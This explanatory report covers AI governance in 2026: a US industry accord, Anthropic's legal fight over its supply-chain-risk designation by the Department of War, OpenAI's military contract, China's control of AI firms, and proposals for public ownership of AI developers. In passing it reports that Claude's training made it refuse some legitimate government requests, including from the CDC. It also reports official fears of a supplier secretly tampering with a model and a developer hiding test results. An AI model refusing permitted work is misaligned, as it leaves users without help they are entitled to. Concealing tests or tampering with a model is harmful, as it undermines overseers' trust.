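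Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose both. If a company falsely claimed publicly to be keeping the promises, the FTC might be able to treat this as deception, though it generally couldn't fine the company for a first offence.

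By early December the accord had a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors would thus start at least a year before Illinois can require them, but the White House did not promise in its statement that the public would see their findings.

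Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, of which Ferguson is a vice chair, is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due at the start of February 2027.

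## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

Laws on frontier AI largely exempt the military, so a company's contract may contain the most specific limits on how American forces use its model. In early 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic remove two such limits. Anthropic refused, the government banned its products, and two federal courts then reached opposite conclusions about the ban.

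### From a $200 million contract to a ban

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the two sides mostly agreed on. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Department of War gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself picks a target and launches the strike.

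Both limits existed only in the contract. Once the department has installed the finished model, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or read what users ask it. If an officer had used Claude to search Americans' private messages, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons alone. He also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote surveillance law. For instance, the government can lawfully buy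 data about people's movements from commercial brokers. It could never hire enough analysts to read it all, but an AI model could use it to compile a file on every American. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

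The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders for national defence. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. The government never tested the act against Anthropic, and it is unclear whether it would have worked. The act's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

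Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the other that it was too valuable to do without. A government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but if it really fears that the supplier will sabotage its weapons, it has little reason to demand more of the supplier's product.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.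 Taken literally, this would have barred a company that supplied bread to an army base from using Claude to do its accounts. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a ban.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

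### OpenAI's contract and the backlash

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Altman was defending this deal when he asked whether governments or companies should have more power over AI. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract language it published mostly referred to existing law and policy. It barred OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract locked in those rules as they stood at the time, but critics doubted that the wording did so.

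OpenAI also kept some technical control. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff, which might let it notice misuse that Anthropic could not have seen. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater".

Many of OpenAI's customers were angry. On 28 February Americans removed the ChatGPT app from their phones almost four times as often as the day before, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. This one-weekend spike doesn't show how many people left for good. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and some later backed the company in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned on 7 March over the agreement.

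Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March, three days after announcing it, he published additional terms that barred the department from intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The terms also barred the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, from using the system without a further change to the contract.

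Customers and employees therefore got stronger terms from OpenAI much faster than either court resolved Anthropic's case. However, the new terms might not stop similar surveillance with AI, because they use the word "intentionally" and the government calls its collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 incidental. Customers also can't check whether the department follows the terms, so they probably wouldn't cancel in large numbers again unless a violation leaked.

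### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government holds that no supplier should be able to veto an elected government's lawful military decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Suppose a hundred armed drones are approaching a warship, and the crew has a minute to decide whether to let an AI system choose which to shoot down first. If some of the attacking craft have people aboard, Anthropic and the Navy might disagree about whether this is lethal autonomous warfare. The captain wouldn't have time to consult an Anthropic executive, and voters couldn't remove that executive for making the wrong decision.

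The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If ten companies each attach their own conditions to parts of one weapon, a commander has to know ten usage policies as well as the laws of war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

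Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, WFMD reports. It still refused to put this in the contract. One plausible reason is that it might need to change its mind quickly if an enemy fielded such weapons first.

The word "lawful" is the weak point in the government's principle, because the government usually decides first, and often in secret, what is lawful. When it demanded Americans' phone records on a legal theory that a court later rejected, a supplier that had promised to support all lawful uses would have found it hard to refuse. Anthropic also had much less of a veto than Hegseth claimed, because it could not stop the department from breaking the contract and using Claude as it liked.

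Anthropic's principle is that no government should punish a company for criticising it or for refusing to allow certain uses of a product. A manufacturer that says its engine isn't safe in icy weather may know something the air force doesn't, and the air force benefits from hearing it. If the air force disagrees, it can buy another engine, but if it can also ruin the manufacturer, other companies will keep quiet about safety problems. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

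The right to criticise also matters to people who don't own any of the company. Voters could form an opinion about military AI in February 2026 because Anthropic argued with the government in public. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not say yes or no.

The two principles don't have to conflict. The department could have ended its contract and bought another model, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its suppliers, and her ruling didn't require it to use Claude. The legal dispute was over the additional steps the department took.

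### What the two courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers certain sensitive military systems, and a company can challenge a decision under it in an ordinary federal court. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 law on the security of government technology, and Congress required challenges under it to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

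| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
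| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a refused contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it should have had notice first | Yes, notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Bans unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Lin had also considered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's announcement on social media, and found that the government had acted mainly to make an example of a critic. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and "arrogance" in their announcements. The department's only analysis of the risk was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael wrote in it that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department's rules required an assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, not from the official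 negotiating the contract.

The department also changed its explanation. In March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it lacked the access to do this, the department said its real concern was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But the department tests every new version before using it and decides when to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

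Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's order to all agencies had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company hadn't shown that he clearly lacked the authority. The order still failed on other grounds, because agencies had carried it out in retaliation for protected speech and without giving Anthropic a chance to respond.

The D.C. Circuit began with a different description of Claude. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media accounts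 in the court record identify this operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

Both judges' descriptions of Claude are accurate but incomplete. The two limits in dispute were contractual promises that Anthropic could not enforce through the software. Claude also refuses some requests because of its training. In 2025, for example, it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Katsas used such refusals to support an exclusion that began as a contract dispute, and he could fairly say that a soldier doesn't care which kind of restriction makes a system fail. But training can make any company's model refuse a task, so this reasoning doesn't explain why the department excluded only Anthropic.

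Lin and Katsas also disagreed about the significance of the overseas operation. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use when talking to another contractor, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. Nobody had tried to stop the operation. Katsas thought it was enough that the exchange had left the department in doubt.

### How both rulings can stand

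The rulings' readings of the statutes are compatible. Katsas accepted that Anthropic trained Claude with "noble intentions", and he thought Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. But he held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without one, according to a summary in National Law Review. He read section 4713 as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the motive. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which suggests hostile intent. A company can therefore be a supply chain risk under section 4713 but not under section 3252.

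Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on a traditional rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. If a museum sign forbids visitors to scratch, stain or otherwise touch the paintings in a harmful way, the last words don't cover a conservator cleaning one. Section 4713 has no words such as "in a harmful way" after "otherwise manipulate", but Henderson thought that "sabotage" and "maliciously" limited the phrase in the same way. She warned that without this limit, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful condition the government disliked.

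Katsas has a point that Congress put "maliciously" before one verb and left it out before "manipulate". But his reading is very broad. National Law Review's summary gives the example of a company that rents out software and can cut off customers who don't pay. Because the company could "deny" the government access, the department might call it a supply chain risk. The department might say the same of a company that sends out software updates. The government would still have to claim that exclusion was necessary for national security, but Anthropic's case suggests that judges may not examine that claim very closely. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to different threats.

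The rulings are harder to reconcile on the constitution. Lin's court saw punishment for speech, while the majority in Washington saw much the same dispute as a disagreement over a contract. The majority noted that the department had tolerated Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published critical essays, which is decent evidence that it was not trying to punish the company for its opinions. However, government lawyers had told Lin's court that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the department's contractual rights. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed danger, which makes it less convincing that the exclusion was simply about a refused term.

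The two constitutional findings can legally coexist because each applies to a different government decision and neither court has to follow the other. Only the Supreme Court could settle the matter for both courts.

Suppose an aerospace company uses Claude to write code for a missile it is building for the Department of War, to schedule shifts at the missile factory, and to plan routes for its separate civilian airline. If the department had only ended its own contract with Anthropic, all three uses could have continued. Hegseth's announcement banned all three, and Lin struck it down. Under the exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld, the company can't use Claude for the missile code but can still use it for the airline. It is unclear whether it can use Claude to schedule shifts, because the rule covers anything a contractor uses "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, and nobody has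 clearly decided whether that includes office software.

Contractors may find it simplest to stop using Claude altogether, so Anthropic can lose business through the exclusion that the government has no right to ban. The government "only had to win once", according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). It also argues that he skipped the notice Congress required. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports.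 That claim is hard to accept because the ruling could apply to ordinary features of much of the software the government buys.

Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, he points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but appeals courts refuse most requests for a rehearing, and we can't tell from three reversals how many similar requests failed. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

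On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he describes are broader than the two limits in the court record, and RedState reports that Anthropic had allowed weapons development.

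### What Anthropic could and could not stop

Anthropic had limited power to check the state. It could refuse to sign, and it kept its two limits despite an ultimatum, a ban and the threat of prosecution. But it couldn't see whether the department was keeping to the old contract. It could do little more than ask, and when an executive asked about the overseas operation, Michael listed this among the reasons to distrust the company. A supplier can't do an inspector's job well if it risks losing its contract by asking how the military uses its product.

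Competition further weakened Anthropic's refusal as a check on the department. The department had a replacement supplier the same day, so the refusal could not keep AI out of surveillance or autonomous weapons. Its main effect was on public opinion. If a well-known company had not refused, far fewer people would have read OpenAI's contract, and OpenAI would have had less reason to revise it.

Anthropic had some leverage because Claude was useful, and a company with a less capable model would have had less. The military kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. In April, while government lawyers were defending the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the NSA and NASA reportedly began using it.

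The government showed how quickly it can hurt a company by imposing the ban three days after the ultimatum. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, many of them worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Yet the government did not get what it wanted. Anthropic kept its limits and later sold shares in a record public offering, partly because Lin had suspended the broadest bans before they could do their full damage. The company still claims to have lost billions in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed the figure.

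This kind of discipline is very different from regulation. Congress had passed no rule requiring AI companies to accept all lawful military uses, and Anthropic had broken no law. A company can read a published rule, challenge it before obeying, and expect its competitors to face the same one, but Anthropic faced a deadline that one official had set in a meeting. OpenAI obtained terms on the same two subjects from the same department that week, and it kept control over safety filters that could also stop a model from doing what a soldier asks. The department could probably exclude OpenAI as well under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", and that decision is largely up to the secretary.

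Later secretaries will also be able to use the statute. People who want governments to control AI can reply that this administration was unusually vindictive, and that another secretary might have ended the contract politely. But if an arrangement is safe only when officials show restraint, it matters who can stop them when they don't.

Section 3252 gives Congress oversight by requiring the secretary to tell congressional committees what milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for it. Voters had no say until the November elections, when the dispute was one issue among many.

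The courts did more. Lin temporarily blocked the bans she was reviewing on 26 March, 27 days after Trump announced the first of them, and ruled against them for good five months later. Robodebt and the phone-records programme took far longer to correct. Anthropic knew at once that the government had harmed it, could afford excellent lawyers, and was suing over decisions that Trump and Hegseth had announced online. The lawsuit also forced the department to file its internal reasoning on a public docket, where anyone could see how weak it was.

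The D.C. Circuit was more cautious, and in April it declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war. Judges know less than generals about what an army needs, and a mistaken order could cost lives. But a government running a national AI programme could nearly always claim that national security was at stake, and a court that deferred every time would rarely be much of a check on the programme.

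The exclusion had been in force for more than eight months by late November. No court had fined anyone or penalised any official, and the only remedy under Lin's ruling was to undo the government's decisions.

The two courts' job was to protect Anthropic from unlawful treatment, and neither had to decide whether AI should conduct mass surveillance or choose whom to kill. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, the department can still buy another company's model and use it in any way it believes the law allows.

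## China, where the state directs the companies

Anthropic refused a demand from the US government, criticised the government in public and sued it. A Chinese AI company would find each of those steps far harder, because its government has more control over companies than the American or European governments had in the earlier cases. The Chinese state is therefore well able to regulate companies, but hardly anyone can regulate the state.

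### How the government controls AI companies

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are supposed to check that their model declines at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. Forbidden content includes pornography, incitement to crime and incitement to overthrow the socialist system, so the process that protects users from harm also protects the Communist Party from criticism.

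The party also operates inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party branch wherever at least three members work, and the large technology companies have party committees. The committees pass on official policy, but outsiders rarely learn whether one changed a particular decision.

A small shareholding can give the state a more definite role in a company. In April 2021 a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The stake gave the fund the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, which an ordinary investor with 1% would not normally get. Some American politicians now want their government to own shares in AI companies too.

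The government can also decide where a company raises money. A platform that holds personal data on more than a million people needs a cybersecurity review before it lists abroad, according to DataGuidance. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in June 2021. Within days the CAC put it under review and ordered app stores to remove its app, and a year later it fined the company $1.2 billion. Jia (2024) notes in *Authoritarian Privacy* that the decision relied partly on a privacy law that was not supposed to apply to conduct before it took effect.

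Executives and researchers may also need informal permission to travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. The law doesn't provide for a court hearing like the one Yahoo got, in a secret US court, before it had to obey the NSA.

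With so many ways to direct AI companies, the government has little need to own them outright. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the arrangement "state steering". It argues that a takeover could drive away the engineers and slow the experiments that make the companies useful. This gives Chinese companies some protection, since officials who want to catch up with American AI need at least some of these companies to survive.

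### The halted listing of Ant Group

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. By 2020 it had also arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans, with banks and other investors supplying about 98% of the money. Ant earned a fee for arranging each loan, but if the borrower defaulted, others bore nearly all the loss. Regulators could reasonably worry that Ant cared more about making loans than about whether people could repay them.

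Ant's shares were to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, after a sale that would have raised at least $34 billion, a record at the time. The securities regulator approved the Shanghai listing on 21 October. Three days later Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops.

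On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. That day the authorities also published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. In the example above, Ant's share would have risen from 200 yuan to 3,000. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, ten days after the speech and two days before trading was due to begin.

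The central bank then made Ant reorganise under its supervision. Ma gave up control of the company in January 2023, and that July regulators fined it 7.1 billion yuan (about $1 billion). The same month, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of what investors would have paid in 2020.

It is hard to say how much of this was financial regulation and how much was punishment for the speech. Ant's lending was risky, but regulators knew that when they approved the listing. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed officials, that President Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the listing after Ma's remarks infuriated him. No Chinese court examined the decision to stop it, whereas a judge in Anthropic's case could read the government's internal memo and check its dates against the government's stated reasons. Ant apologised to investors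 and promised to comply.

Ant had yielded to the public once before. In January 2018 users discovered that it had enrolled many of them in its credit-scoring service without their consent. After users protested online, Ant removed the setting and apologised for its "idiocy", and the CAC rebuked it within days. Chinese customers can sometimes get a company to change a practice quickly, particularly when the government agrees with them.

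### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

The government was more orderly in regulating AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, a lover or a dead relative. It opened a draft for public comment in December 2025 and adopted the final rules on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, but exempt customer service and work assistants.

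Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- Providers may not encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users into decisions that harm them.
- They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.
- They must remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems suicidal.
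- Before launch, they must assess the service's safety and send the report to provincial regulators. App stores must check that they have done so.

The rules themselves set a maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. California can fine a company over 30 times as much for a single violation of SB 53. Yet China's largest AI companies acted before the rules took effect. Tencent withdrew its custom characters on 30 June. On 4 July Alibaba and ByteDance told users that they would remove theirs too, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026), and they had done so by 15 July.

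The fine was trivial, but regulators can also suspend a service that breaks the rules, and an app store can remove it. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* reports that ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. ByteDance would have been foolish to risk an app of that size for one feature, especially when it would need the same officials' goodwill for its next product.

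The companies also removed more than the rules clearly required. Adults may still have AI companions, but the rules leave it unclear which services count as emotional, and Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that both companies cited this uncertainty. Vague rules make a company cautious when the regulator can do it so much damage, and much of the harm falls on users. Some lost characters they had trained to speak like someone who had died. A user named Li told Fortune (2026) that the loss felt like being half of a couple forced apart by parents. Some parents of young children, however, were relieved that the features were gone.

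The benefit is less certain. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns. Maoxiang's privacy policy said in July only that it "may" verify a user's age. Children can get around the checks with an adult's identity number, and smaller companion apps kept running. Even so, the Chinese government turned a draft into binding national rules in less than seven months. In the US, the FTC sent questions about companion chatbots to seven companies in September 2025. Just Security notes that nearly a year later the agency had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

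### What binds the state's own surveillance

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to state bodies as well as companies. Anyone who collects personal data must normally tell the person concerned. A state body does not have to if another law requires secrecy, or if telling the person would "impede" its duties. Police can use this exception to avoid alerting a kidnapper whose phone they are tracking, but they can also use it when they track a journalist's phone.

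Companies and state bodies also face different penalties. Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover for a serious breach. When a state body breaks the law, a higher authority tells it to correct the problem and disciplines the officials responsible. DigiChina's *How will China’s Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), written while the law was a draft, described the law's limits on the state as largely aspirational. It noted that Chinese courts can't hear administrative lawsuits about defence and are reluctant to judge national security matters.

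In July 2022, a hacker offered to sell data on possibly a billion people, apparently from a Shanghai police database. Later that month, the CAC announced its fine against Didi for mishandling personal data. But censors removed discussion of the police leak, and if anyone punished the police, the public never heard of it.

Court records suggest that people rarely use the law against the state. In August 2023 Jia found 165 cases that mentioned it in the national database of judgments. Of these, 83 were criminal and 50 were civil, but only one was administrative, the category for lawsuits against government agencies. The database is incomplete, and courts may leave out sensitive cases, so the true number could be higher. In the cases Jia describes where a privacy claim conflicted with a state interest, the courts ruled for the state. One court let a pharmacy keep a customer's data because of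 pandemic rules, and another sided with a neighbourhood committee.

State bodies sometimes restrain each other. Public prosecutors made a county farm office in Jiangxi province take down the bank details and identity numbers of more than 1,000 farmers. In 2019 a commission of the national legislature found no legal basis for rules in two regions that let traffic police search drivers' phones, and the regions repealed them. Drivers had complained online about such searches, so public opinion probably helped. But prosecutors and legislators answer to the same party as the police, and these were mistakes by local officials that the national leadership had no reason to defend.

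Jia argues that the leadership adopted privacy law partly to protect its own surveillance. Punishing data thieves, companies and careless local officials lets it present itself as the defender of people's privacy, which makes people more willing to accept its cameras. This fits what the government publishes, though outsiders can't read the leadership's private discussions. In one survey, 60% of Chinese respondents trusted their central government's use of facial recognition, compared with 35% of Americans, but some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to express distrust to a stranger.

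### When public anger worked

During the pandemic, people in China needed a green code on a phone app to travel or enter many buildings. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 people to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. The victims could see the abuse on their phones, and many were healthy and had not been near an outbreak. After a national outcry, the city disciplined five officials within about ten days.

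The codes lasted until the end of the year. On 24 November 2022 a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue. Protests spread to cities across the country, and some protesters called for Xi to resign. On 7 December the government abandoned most lockdowns and code checks, and six days later it shut down a national app that tracked people's travel through their phones.

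This is the best documented case of public anger reducing state surveillance in China, but anger wasn't the only reason for the change. The government had begun to relax its rules two weeks before the fire, the virus was already spreading out of control, and lockdowns were damaging the economy. The protests probably hastened a decision the leadership would have had to make anyway. The government also kept its other surveillance tools, and police reportedly used phone data and facial recognition to find people who had attended the protests.

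Surveillance in the Xinjiang region, where most Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities live, met no such resistance. Police there used a data system that combined camera footage, phone records and personal files to flag people as suspicious. According to documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which they called education and training, and placed 706 under criminal detention.

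These figures became public in November 2019, more than two years later, only because someone took a great risk to leak them. China called the documents fake. The next month it said everyone in the camps had "graduated", but outsiders can't inspect the region freely enough to check. No Chinese court is known to have penalised any official for the system.

The pandemic codes affected nearly everyone, including people the government didn't want to anger. The system in Xinjiang targeted a minority, and most other Chinese people could neither see it nor safely object to it.

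### What this means for the comparison

The case for private AI development depends on a state strong enough to discipline the companies. China has such a state, and its companies obey it. But suppose the police ask an AI company for a model that uses phone records to predict who will join a protest. The state's control over the company would help the police get the model sooner, because the company can't safely refuse. The regulator that registers the company's models answers to the same party as the police, and a newspaper that exposed the project would risk closure.

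A Chinese company might have refused such a request without outsiders knowing. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of this work goes on. The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved with the military, but the lack of evidence is less reassuring because China doesn't publish its military contracts.

Checks on the American government took years to end its bulk collection of phone records, but a court and Congress could act once the public knew about it. Supporters of government control over AI can fairly point out that China protected teenagers from manipulative chatbots faster than the United States did. This is good evidence that a strong state can make companies obey, but it doesn't show whether the public could stop that state from misusing the same technology.

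## Proposals for public ownership and a national AGI project

China's state directs its AI companies while owning very little of them. Some Americans want their government to own much more, from 5% to all of each leading developer, and others want a single government project to build AGI. Each proposal would change who can find out what a developer is doing and who can make it stop. The table also includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's plan to keep AI companies private, sell their shares worldwide and leave governments to write the rules.

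| Proposal | Owner | Who directs it | Who regulates it | Who can inspect it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half public stake | A federal fund and private investors, 50% each | A board that includes the fund's directors | Existing federal and state agencies | The fund's directors, plus existing regulators | Senate bill, in committee since June |
| 5% public stake | Mostly private investors | Existing management | Existing federal and state agencies | Nobody new | Preliminary talks, reported in July |
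| Nationalizing failed developers | The federal government | Agency heads | Mainly Congress | Congress, inspectors general, and the public through records requests | An essay, no bill |
| Government-led AGI project | One government or several | Officials of the member countries | The project itself, unless its founders create a separate regulator | Member governments | None publicly known |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | The company's board | The host government, and other countries within their borders | The host government's regulators | A working paper, close to the present system in some ways |

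### Half the shares, with votes

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give a federal fund half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, leaving its existing shareholders with half of the company. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

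The bill applies this tax again whenever a company issues more shares, although the senator calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a company has 200 shares worth $1 billion each, half of them in the fund. An investor buys 20 new shares for $20 billion, so the company must give the fund another 20. The company is now worth $220 billion and has 240 shares, so the investor's 20 are immediately worth $18.3 billion, $1.7 billion less than she paid. Investors would therefore pay less for new shares, and developers would find it harder to raise money.

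Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Their job would be to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the companies' solvency. They would also put directors on each company's board, and those directors could favour these goals over profit without fear of a shareholder lawsuit.

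In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. His bill may give it more, because it tells the fund's commissioners to elect as many directors as the fund's shares allow. In many American companies, the candidates with the most votes win the board seats. If the fund and private investors each own 100 shares, and the fund votes all of its shares while the investors vote only 90, the fund's candidates win every seat.

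The fund's directors could monitor companies closely on the public's behalf. A director can normally read a company's internal records, so in the earlier example of the developer that hid 50 of its 200 tests, the directors could have seen all of them. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter but not confidential company information, so the public might still not learn of the 50 tests unless the directors forced the company to release them.

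One clause in the bill could defeat the senator's aim of letting Americans slow AI down. To protect competition, it bars the commission from voting its shares in rival companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. If the commissioners voted for both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training, a court might well call that coordination. But a pause by one company may achieve little while its competitors carry on, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its own pledge.

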